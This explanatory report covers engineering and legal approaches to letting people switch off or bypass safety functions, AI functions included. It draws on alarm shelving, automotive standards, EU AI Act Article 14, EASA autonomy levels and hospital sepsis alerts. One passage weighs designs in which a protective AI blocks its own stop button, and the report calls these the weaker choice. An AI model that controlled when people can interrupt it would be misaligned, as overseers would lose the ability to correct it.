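Refineries and chemical plants have long dealt with daily false alarms. Two alarm management standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, describe shelving, in which an operator temporarily suppresses an alarm and the system records the suppression.

Suppose the level sensor on a tank is faulty and its alarm goes off every few minutes. The operator shelves that alarm for four hours while a technician looks at the sensor. The alarm moves from the main list to a list of shelved alarms, which everyone in the control room can see. The system records the action, and plants often ask the operator to enter a reason. After four hours the alarm returns automatically, unless the operator has already brought it back.

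Shelving an alarm combines several of the limits that car and aircraft rules apply separately. It affects one alarm, ends after a set time and stays visible. A time limit suits a plant better than a reset at the next start, since a plant may run for months without a restart. Operators starting a shift can see from the list of shelved alarms which warnings they can't rely on.

The standards distinguish shelving from other ways of suppressing an alarm. If a repair will last weeks, the plant takes the alarm out of service under a maintenance procedure, which normally requires authorisation. If the operators have deliberately stopped a pump, the control system can suppress the low-flow alarm automatically, because low flow is then expected. Neither case should depend on an operator shelving the same alarm again at the start of every shift.

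The method's main weakness is that an operator can renew a four-hour suppression indefinitely, just as a driver can switch off lane keeping every morning. The plant at least has a log, so an engineer can find the alarms that operators shelve most often and repair or redesign them. The plant can also exclude its most critical alarms from shelving or require a supervisor's approval to shelve them. Shelving an alarm doesn't disable any automatic shutdown linked to it, because disabling a shutdown requires a bypass under a separate procedure.

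An AI function can use the same method only if its designer has divided its output into parts that a person can recognise. If a system watches a plant through 20 cameras and steam blocks the view of one, operators could shelve that camera's alarm for two hours and post a guard there. If the system produces only a general "hazard detected" alarm, they have to suppress the alarms from all 20 cameras to silence one.

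## Treating the switch in a safety assessment

A plant that lets operators shelve alarms, or a carmaker that lets drivers turn off lane keeping, has to show that the system is still safe enough when they do. Engineers show this in a safety assessment, where they list the hazards, rate them, choose measures against them and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They can easily overlook the switch if they assess only the working function and treat switching it off as the user's decision.

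A complete assessment covers the product with the function on, with it off, and while it changes from one to the other. In each case, the team asks what hazards arise, whether the user can control them, and what else would prevent harm if the user can't.

### With the function on

When the function is on, the hazards come from wrong outputs, which carmakers analyse under two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers systems that have no fault but perform too poorly for the situation, such as the camera that reads the "60" on the truck's tarpaulin. This is the typical problem with a trained model.

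Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the injuries (S0 to S3), how often the driving situation occurs (E1 to E4) and controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) describes controllability as the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. Its ratings range from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

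The three ratings together give a safety level from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that assigns these levels. For example, an event that can cause severe injuries (S2) in a very common situation (E4) gets level A if drivers can control it easily, B if they normally can, and C if they hardly can.

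An off switch seldom improves the controllability rating. A driver whose car brakes for no reason can override it by pressing the accelerator within a second or so, but can't find a switch in a menu that quickly. The team can therefore count the override towards controllability, but not the switch, which only helps to prevent the next false braking.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of how assessors can rely too much on the driver. A car wrongly offers hands-off driving on a road that runs beside a motorway, and the driver accepts. This event gets a QM rating in the ISO 26262 analysis, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that the team still has to examine the risk under ISO 21448, because the driver may not know that the function is unsuitable there. Assessors also need evidence for the similar assumption that the driver can always switch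 the function off.

### With the function off

The provider built the switch, so the team should treat the off state as normal use, not as a failure. The danger depends on what remains once the AI function is off.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system for ships that refuel with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the system forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves if the gas reaches a concentration that can ignite. Operators who turned off the forecast would lose the early warning and might have more shutdowns, but they would still have the shutdown system as the last barrier.

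In a car, the driver is often the only fallback. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports a study in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic under time pressure. Without AI, they made errors in about 15% of cases when they had six to eight seconds, and in 20% when they had five. The AI alone did better. These rates don't carry over to ordinary driving, but they are a reason not to assume that the driver will notice the hazard.

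A car with the function switched off can also be more dangerous than one that never had it, because drivers may keep leaving tasks to it. *Considering human/machine interactions* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) describes the same risk when people change to a car with fewer functions.

### During the change

Switching from automated to manual control takes time. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers need 8 to 10 seconds to take over comfortably from a car that has been driving itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 290 to 360 metres in that time.

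When a driverless car hands control to a fallback, Shinde and colleagues require the transfer to finish before the fault can cause harm and to create no new hazards. They also distinguish the fallback that engineers designed from the one achievable on the road. For example, a car cannot stop on the hard shoulder as planned if the shoulder is blocked. Both ideas apply equally to a switch that a person presses.

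The logic that hands over control can fail too. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on such fallbacks, notes that work on safety algorithms tends to neglect this problem.

Turning a function back on needs the same care. If a plant removes a bypass while the sensor still shows a dangerous value, the process may shut down at once. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky*, describes software that blocks the removal until the value is back to normal. (Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells the software.)

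### How the switch itself can go wrong

A switch is a measure against wrong outputs, but it also creates a risk. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to check whether a measure against one risk creates another.

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and instructions last. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes a similar order for industrial equipment. Telling drivers in the manual to turn off a function when it performs badly is therefore the weakest remedy. The provider should first improve the function or restrict it to conditions in which it works.

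*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises four kinds of control error described by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They make a useful checklist for assessing a switch.

| Control error | Example with a switch | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The user brushes the button or turns off the wrong function | Separate controls that need two deliberate actions |
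| Missing action | The user leaves a faulty function on, or the switch doesn't respond | Fault indication and a self-test of the switch |
| Wrong timing | The driver turns off the steering in a bend | Change over only when the driver is holding the wheel |
| Too long or too short | The user forgets to turn the function back on, or it returns before the fault is gone | A time limit, and a reminder before it expires |

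Plants have similar problems with traditional key switches. Elliott lists as weaknesses that someone can bypass the wrong instrument, that anybody can turn the switches, and that they leave no record of who did.

The indicator light needs its own analysis. If it shows a function as on when the function is off, the user may rely on protection that doesn't exist. ISO names this confusion as a direct cause of hazards.

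ISO 21448 covers misuse that a carmaker can reasonably foresee, but excludes deliberate abuse. A driver who turns off an annoying function and forgets about it has only used a button that the carmaker supplied, so the carmaker can't exclude that behaviour from the assessment as abuse. It might exclude cutting the camera's cable.

### Why a protection with a switch earns less credit

In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion when a protective function is needed. A function that fails on 1% of demands lets through one hazardous event in 100, so it reduces the risk 100-fold.

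Suppose people also bypass the function for 2% of the time, and demands are equally likely at any time. The function then fails on all the demands that come during a bypass and on 1% of the others:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

It now fails on 2.98% of demands, and the risk reduction falls from 100-fold to about 34-fold. An assessment that still uses the 100-fold figure understates the remaining risk by a factor of about three.

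| Change to the example | Demands without protection | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98% | 34-fold |
| Function fails on only 0.1% of demands | 2.1% | 48-fold |
| Bypass for only 0.2% of the time | 1.2% | 83-fold |
| Other measures catch 95% of demands during a bypass | 1.08% | 93-fold |
| A tenth of all demands come during a bypass | 10.9% | 9-fold |

Making the function ten times as reliable helps much less than cutting the bypass time to a tenth. If the function is bypassed 2% of the time, it can't reduce the risk more than 50-fold, even if it never fails.

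The last row applies if people turn a function off where they need it most, for example lane keeping on narrow roads. The share of time with the function off then understates the lost protection. In a plant that does its maintenance while the process is stopped, that share overstates the lost protection.

Several layers of protection help much less if people bypass them together. Two independent functions that each fail on 1% of demands reduce the risk 10,000-fold. If maintenance staff switch both off together for 2% of the time, the reduction drops to about 50-fold.

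### What process plants require before a bypass

IEC 61511, the standard for protective systems in the process industry, has the most detailed rules for this problem. According to the passages Elliott quotes from its second edition, designers must minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present and protect the bypass control, for example with a key or password. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough.

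Operators need to know how long the bypass may last and what to do before it, during it and before removing it. Kenexis, a consultancy that produces a podcast on the standard, stresses that no device should stay in bypass indefinitely. The standard lists automatic enforcement of the time limit and a cap on simultaneous bypasses only as options to consider. The calculation with two functions is a good argument for the cap.

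A private driver can't carry out a hazard analysis before pressing a button, so the carmaker has to do it for them. For instance, it can let the driver turn off automatic braking but keep the warning on.

### What the AI-specific documents add

TR 5469 sorts AI systems by their role in safety. Flehmig and colleagues explain that the levels run from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it is outside the safety function and can't interfere with it. Their hydrogen forecast is at level D. If users have not come to depend on a level D system, they can switch it off without losing any protection that the assessment relies on. Switching off an A1 system, however, removes part of the safety system.

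To contain an AI function's errors, the report also suggests adding a conventional backup and a detector that switches to it, limiting what the AI may do, or combining several models' outputs by vote. Limiting what the AI may do can also give users less reason to switch the function off, as with lane keeping that steers only at solid lines.

A backup has to be safe enough to rely on by itself. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) discusses aircraft designs in which engineers normally apply the strictest assurance level to the main function and a lower one to the backup. When the main function is AI, the paper suggests applying the strictest level to the backup and a lower one to the AI. It also finds little evidence that AI functions can reliably detect their own failures, which they would have to do to hand over to the backup.

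The user is sometimes the backup for an AI function. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepts a fail-safe state in which a car's AI shuts down and the driver takes over, while a robot vacuum cleaner can simply switch off. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends an "AI mode switcher" that lets users turn the AI on and off whenever they need to, with a guard that allows activation only under suitable conditions. A safety-relevant function may also need a guard on deactivation.

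ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the two older standards to AI in cars. Its section on operation covers misuse prevention, field data and countermeasures. But neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor TR 5469 has a clause devoted to a user's off switch, so a provider has to work out the rules for such a switch from the general standards.

More guidance may follow. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing the TS 22440 series to succeed TR 5469. Comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues described the series as still under development in October. The current edition of ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is already due for revision.

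### An example: braking for stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the safety requirements for a model that detects stop signs. When a sign is within 80 metres, the model must detect it in 95% of camera frames and locate it to within 1.2 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames without a sign.

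Hawkins wrote these requirements for an autonomous driving platform. Suppose a carmaker puts the model into an ordinary car so that the car brakes if the driver approaches a stop sign without slowing down. Should the driver be able to switch off the automatic braking?

At 30 frames per second, the last requirement would still allow almost 18 false detections a minute, so the car must not brake because of a detection in a single frame. Requiring the detection to appear in several frames in a row removes random errors, but it doesn't help with a stop sign printed on an advertising board, which looks the same in every frame.

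The team lists the main hazards in each state.

| State | Hazard | Can the driver control it? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | The car brakes for an advertising board and the car behind hits it | Often, with the accelerator | Limit the braking force |
| On | Driver and function both miss a sign | No | Improve detection |
| Off | The driver misses a sign | No | Keep a warning on |
| Off | The driver thinks the function is on | Only by checking the dashboard | Permanent light |
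| Changing | The driver turns the function off while it is braking for a real sign | Yes, with the brake pedal | Finish the braking first |
| Changing | The function returns just before a sign and brakes hard | Partly | Turn it back on only when the car starts |

The team rates the false braking S2 for severity and E4 for exposure. If tests show that drivers can normally cancel it with the accelerator, controllability is C2 and the safety level is B. Without that override, controllability would be C3 and the safety level would be C.

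Next, the team compares three designs. It assumes that drivers miss one stop sign in 1,000, that the function fails at 1% of those missed signs, and that the function must cut the number of stop signs drivers run by a factor of at least 20. These figures and the off rates below are invented, although the 10% off rate is close to the 13% of lane systems that researchers found switched off in American cars.

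| Design | Off at missed signs | Signs run per million | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No function | – | 1,000 | – |
| No off switch | 0% | 10 | 100-fold |
| Off until the next start | 2% | 30 | 34-fold |
| Off until someone turns it back on | 10% | 109 | 9-fold |

The lasting switch does not meet the target. Having no switch protects best against missed signs, but a driver whose camera has come loose might face false braking at every other junction. The driver could cancel it each time, but only after the car had started to slow down with traffic behind it. The team therefore chooses a switch that resets at the next start. If its tests had found almost no repeated false braking, leaving out the switch would have been better.

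The written safety argument could be this short:

> With this function, drivers run at most one twentieth as many stop signs as they would without it. Tests show that it fails at no more than 1% of the signs that drivers miss. In a trial fleet, drivers had it switched off at about 2% of those signs, and the claim holds as long as that share is no more than 4%. Drivers can cancel false braking immediately with the accelerator. If it keeps happening, they can turn off the braking with two deliberate actions. The warning stays on, a light shows that the braking is off, and the braking turns back on the next time the car starts. The carmaker will review this argument before every change to the model, and whenever drivers have the braking off at more than 3% of stop signs.

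The off rate is the least reliable number in this argument. People in a trial fleet know they are being watched and may behave differently, and those who turn the function off may also be the ones who miss more signs. The gap between 2% and 4% allows for some of this error.

### When the model changes

A new version of the model can invalidate the argument even if it detects more signs. Suppose an update makes the function brake on weaker evidence, which halves its failures from 1% to 0.5% of the signs that drivers miss. The function also brakes falsely more often, so drivers switch it off more often, leaving it off at 5% of missed signs instead of 2%. It is now off or failing at about 5.5% of missed signs, and the reduction drops from 34-fold to 18-fold, below the target.

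The carmaker would not discover this by testing only the model, because the loss comes from drivers' reactions. It could release the update to a small share of cars first and compare how often drivers switch the function off in those cars and in the rest of the fleet.

Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval before a modified AI system goes back into operation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also calls for reassessment at regular intervals and whenever someone identifies a possible new risk. The reassessment should also cover driving with the function switched off, because after two years with a function that works well, drivers may watch for stop signs less carefully than the original assessors assumed.

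### The off rate as a warning sign

A rise in the share of users who switch a function off can reveal a problem before there are enough accidents to show it. Suppose 300 of the 400 drivers who turned off automatic braking in one city last month did so near the same junction. The carmaker should check whether something there, such as an advertising board, is triggering the brakes by mistake. Elliott makes a similar point about industrial plants, where records of bypassed safety systems can expose problems with design, operation or maintenance.

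The carmaker should record how long stop-sign braking is off and count the stop signs drivers pass during that time. The model could keep detecting signs silently while the braking is off and record whether the driver stopped. This would replace the weakest assumption in the safety argument with a measurement, though drivers would need to know about the recording.

A low off rate doesn't prove that the function works well, since drivers may not notice its errors or may not find the switch. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a related problem with the safety drivers who supervise test cars. Developers fix the dangerous behaviour that these drivers notice, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that people find hard to detect. A carmaker that sees its off rate fall after an update should check the number of missed signs before concluding that the function has improved.

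### Disabling a whole fleet or site

If the carmaker finds a serious fault, it may want to disable the braking function in every car by remote command. This can be the right decision, but it has a large effect on the calculation. One week without the function is 1.9% of a year, so it removes about as much protection as all the drivers in the example do by switching the function off themselves.

The carmaker should therefore decide in advance who may give the command. Under one workable rule, a safety manager and a second person from outside the product team must both agree, and the command must name the affected versions or regions and expire on a fixed date. Somebody then has to justify any extension, which nobody had to do for the suppressed altitude warning at Guam. In an emergency, the safety manager could act alone and have the decision reviewed the next day.

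Before they set off, drivers need a message explaining why the function is missing. If the braking is active when the command arrives, the car should wait until it has stopped before switching the function off.

A plant can divide the authority to switch off protection according to how much would be lost. A shift supervisor might bypass one gas detector for four hours with a guard in place, while disabling the AI function across the site would need the plant manager's approval and a new hazard analysis. The person who answers for lost production shouldn't be able to approve it alone.

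An attacker who gained control of the remote command could also turn off the protection in every car or across the whole site. Elliott urges plants to secure their bypass software against such attacks. A carmaker should list a false command among the hazards of the switch.

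## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, which covers human oversight of these systems, mentions a "stop" button. The article is meant for people who oversee AI for an organisation and does not create a general right to switch AI off. Nobody has to comply with it before December 2027.

### What overseers must be able to do

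Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 4, the overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The rest of the list covers control over the system, and the table applies that part to an AI system that tunes the combustion in a hotel's gas boiler.

| Overseers must be able to | Example |
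|---|---|
| Decide not to use the system | Run the burner on a fixed setting |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Put the gas mixture back to its previous value |
| Intervene in the operation, or interrupt it | Shut the burner down with the gas valve closed |

Muting isn't on the list, although it is often the least harmful response to a false alarm.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must enable overseers to do the things on this list only "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a technician on call. A summary above the article omits this qualification and states that humans "must be able to monitor, interpret, and override the system",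 but the summary is not legally binding.

### Why a private driver gets no switch from Article 14

Paragraph 4 protects the position of the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

A driver on a private trip is not a deployer under the Act. Article 2(10), included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts people from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. So nobody assigns oversight in a private car or a family home, and the people there cannot claim anything under paragraph 4.

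The hotel's boiler might be the same model as the one in the house next door. The hotel, as a deployer, has to give a competent person authority over the AI function, but the family next door has no such person. The family may still get the same controls, because the manufacturer is unlikely to build a separate version for homes. The first paragraph of Article 14 also requires effective oversight by "natural persons" without mentioning deployers, so a consumer group could argue that household products need a usable control too. But that paragraph imposes a design duty on the manufacturer, which falls well short of giving users a right to an off switch.

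Even in the hotel, the article doesn't entitle every employee to switch the function off. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources, so the hotel could give that authority to its technician and not to the receptionist. If it made the technician responsible for oversight but let only head office switch the function off, the technician would arguably lack the necessary authority.

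Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The article does not require the deployer to tell the authority when staff turn off a protective system because it annoys them. It also doesn't specify what should replace a suspended system. A hotel that suspends its boiler's combustion AI has to work out for itself whether the boiler can safely run on a fixed setting or must stay off.

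### Which systems are high-risk

For AI in products, the test has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

Consumer products can meet both conditions for the high-risk class. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission expects most AI in smart home appliances to fail the first, because a malfunctioning washing machine or thermostat usually causes inconvenience rather than danger. Manufacturers of some products can avoid third-party assessment by applying official standards in full. The draft still treats these products as requiring that assessment, so manufacturers can't avoid the high-risk class by choosing the easier procedure.

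For stand-alone systems, Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

The "Digital Omnibus", the amending regulation of July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on its intended purpose, as the Commission's draft had proposed. The European Parliament and Council also excluded functions that only provide convenience, unless their failure "would endanger health and safety".

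That last phrase leaves out property, which the definition itself still mentions. Suppose an AI function plans a house's heating around the family's habits, and a fault lets the pipes freeze and burst while they are away, flooding the house but hurting nobody. Under the old definition, the danger to property could have made the function a safety component. Under the new text, it is probably excluded because it is a convenience function that endangers no one's health, though the two provisions don't fit together well.

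The draft guidelines can't settle this point, because they came out in May and quote the old definition. The consultation on them ran until 23 July, according to Secure Privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) doesn't mention a final version in its 24 November roundup of the latest developments, so one had apparently not appeared by then.

Even the final guidelines won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national market surveillance authorities to follow the Commission's reading. A provider that decides its boiler is not high-risk, contrary to an example in the guidelines, may be right, but it should document its reasons.

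### When the duty begins

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed both dates.

| System | Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change to their design |
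| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row covers the whole type and model, not just the units already sold. If a manufacturer lawfully sells a single boiler of a new model in July 2028, it can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14. This gives it a reason to leave the design alone, because a major redesign would trigger the new duties even if it reduced false alarms.

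The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it complies with the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for "appropriate and proportionate" oversight of a boiler or a lift.

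Some products may face lighter requirements under Article 14. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027.

### Cars, aircraft and machines

Most of the functions discussed so far are in cars and aircraft, and Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment, has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Section B covers vehicles and aviation, among others. AI in these products can be high-risk too, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to it, and these don't include Article 14 or Article 26. The high-risk requirements have to be introduced through each sector's own legislation.

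The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Under the rules in force before July 2026, a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell would have had to comply directly with Article 14. The Commission must now add requirements for such systems to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on oversight, and keep the level of protection consistent with the Act.

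The Act is less strict about aviation. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the same requirements "into account", so it has to consider a stop function but need not copy Article 14 word for word. The Act uses similar wording for vehicles. Until the Commission adopts new vehicle rules, the existing ones still determine which functions a driver may turn off.

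The AI Act provisions that the machinery rules must reflect are mainly design requirements and manufacturers' duties. They do not include Article 26, which the aviation clauses also leave out. A factory may therefore get a robot designed for oversight but have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer or to suspend the robot's use. Workplace safety law may impose much the same duties.

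### How much authority pilots keep

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out what the requirements mean for aircraft. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes how to show that AI in aviation is trustworthy and covers technical assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal builds on earlier work in which EASA sorted AI systems into levels. The table combines EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) with Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024).

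| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the human's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, with safeguards | Limited: the human can override it, typically after an alert |
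| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None: the human can't override it |

Issue 3 of the concept paper exists in draft, so details may still change.

At the lower levels, pilots have little need for a special control because they can ignore advice they distrust. From Level 2, the AI also acts, so the pilot needs a way to override its actions. But a pilot could overrule one manoeuvre at Level 3A and still have no way to turn the function off for the rest of the flight.

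Level 3B looks like the opposite of what Article 14 requires. EASA's example of a reason to use it is keeping the aircraft safe after human oversight has been lost. If the only pilot is unconscious, there is no reason for an automatic landing function to wait for human input, and a confused passenger who grabs the controls might do more harm than good. If the pilot wakes up, the case for denying them control is much weaker. Whether a function belongs at Level 3B should therefore depend on whether a competent person is available at that moment.

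### When the protection has to stay on

The same conflict arises with pressure equipment, where Article 14 applies directly. One of the Commission's examples of a safety component is an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. An overseer must be able to stop such a system, but if it protects a chemical reactor, stopping it during a runaway reaction could burst the vessel.

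Paragraph 4 resolves most of this problem by describing a procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that turned off the protection and left the reactor running would not satisfy it. The provider can design the button so that it also cuts the heating and the feed, and keeps the AI active until the pressure has fallen. Likewise, if the stop button in the robot cell halts the robot, the people inside no longer need the camera to detect them.

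If a reactor is already out of control, it may be unable to reach a safe state once the AI protecting it is switched off. The provider then needs either a conventional relief valve that works without the AI or a way to block the stop button until the danger has passed. The provider can defend blocking as proportionate because paragraph 4 requires each ability only as far as it is appropriate. But blocking is the weaker design, because an AI that has misjudged the situation would also control when people can interrupt it.

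The risk-management rule, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to balance them appropriately. The remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, including risk from misuse the provider can reasonably foresee. If operators would predictably use an unguarded switch to avoid lost production, the provider can't justify the switch by citing Article 14.

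The ability to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system is harder to reconcile with a protection that must stay on, but the plant chooses who holds that authority. It could let a safety manager approve a bypass for maintenance once other protection is in place, and give the operators at the panel only the emergency stop. Restricted switches like those process plants already use are therefore compatible with the article.

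If proportionality is relied on too readily, a provider could call any function protective and refuse to let people turn it off. MCAS was also meant to make the aircraft safer, and its pilots needed a way to stop it. The Act gives some protection against this because it requires oversight to increase with a system's risks and autonomy, and both are high for an automatic function that can control a reactor or an aircraft. A provider that leaves out the switch should have to show what people can do when the function itself is the hazard. No court has had to rule on this because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

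### Awareness of automation bias

A stop button helps only if overseers realise they should press it. Article 14 therefore requires that they be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency" to rely too much on the system.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise this approach in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Automation bias depends on how a system presents its output and on the conditions in which people work with it. In their view, the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address either cause. A provider can't see that a hospital ward is short of staff at night. The deployer can, but carries less of the responsibility. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can enforce a duty of awareness, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias itself.

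The medical trials support the argument that changing the design can help where knowing about the problem is not enough. AI training did not stop doctors from following planted errors, but traffic-light ratings of each recommendation improved the scores of doctors who also had AI training. A provider could still try to meet the Act's awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual.

Other provisions of the Act cover part of the gap. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which is not possible when a system's design leads users to agree with it uncritically. Article 9 requires providers to address risks through design before relying on information and training, and to consider the context in which they expect people to use the system. Deployers must give overseers the "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time to check an output. An authority would therefore have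 some legal basis for acting against a badly designed system, but it would have to build its argument from several general provisions.

The Omnibus has meanwhile weakened a related duty, which required providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "support the development" of this knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter rule on competence and training, but it covers only the people who oversee high-risk systems.

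Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to account. This is still possible because the standards bodies have not finished their work. A standard could, for instance, require a provider to plant errors in a system's output and measure how many of them typical overseers catch in the time they would normally have. An authority could check that result, but it can't check whether overseers are aware of automation bias.

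## Switching off AI in medical software

A nurse can usually disregard a wrong AI alert but can't turn off alerts for the whole ward. Hospitals divide the power to turn them off among three levels.

| Who decides | What they do | Patients it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Disregards one output while the AI stays on | One |
| Department | Raises the threshold for alerts, or hides some of them | Everyone in the department |
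| Hospital | Withdraws the model | Everyone in the hospital |

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, disregarded an AI system's warning of possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The nurse in charge told him to give her intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, realised that her kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

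The woman may well have had sepsis, as the alert indicated. The danger came from the treatment the protocol specified for such alerts. Withdrawing the model would have been a poor remedy, because other patients with sepsis do need fluids quickly.

Being free to reject an output doesn't always save clinicians time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to check every alert, so only someone more senior can decide to reduce this work.

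A department can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but it would then miss more cases. One widely used sepsis model, from the patient-records software company Epic, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the University of Michigan's hospital alerts staff at a score of 6 for inpatients, and that many other hospitals use 5 or 6. Taken literally, a score of 6 means a 94% chance that the patient will not develop sepsis in that time, so these hospitals accept many false alarms.

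Departments can also learn from the outputs that clinicians reject. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026) reports that a speaker at the European radiology congress linked radiologists' use of a "reject AI" button to later decisions about withdrawing a product. The department may see a pattern in rejections that look isolated to each radiologist.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its alerts from the Epic model in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee for clinical AI, told Piatek that nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The committee then took the model out of use.

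Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against data from four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day.

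The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but that doesn't prove the extra alerts were false. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and attribute them to "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. They say the pandemic changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

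Wong and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why more of them set off an alert. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were accurate, but they point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. Many hospitals had also built their response to the alert around bacterial sepsis, which may not suit patients with COVID-19. Singh co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent accounts of the decision.

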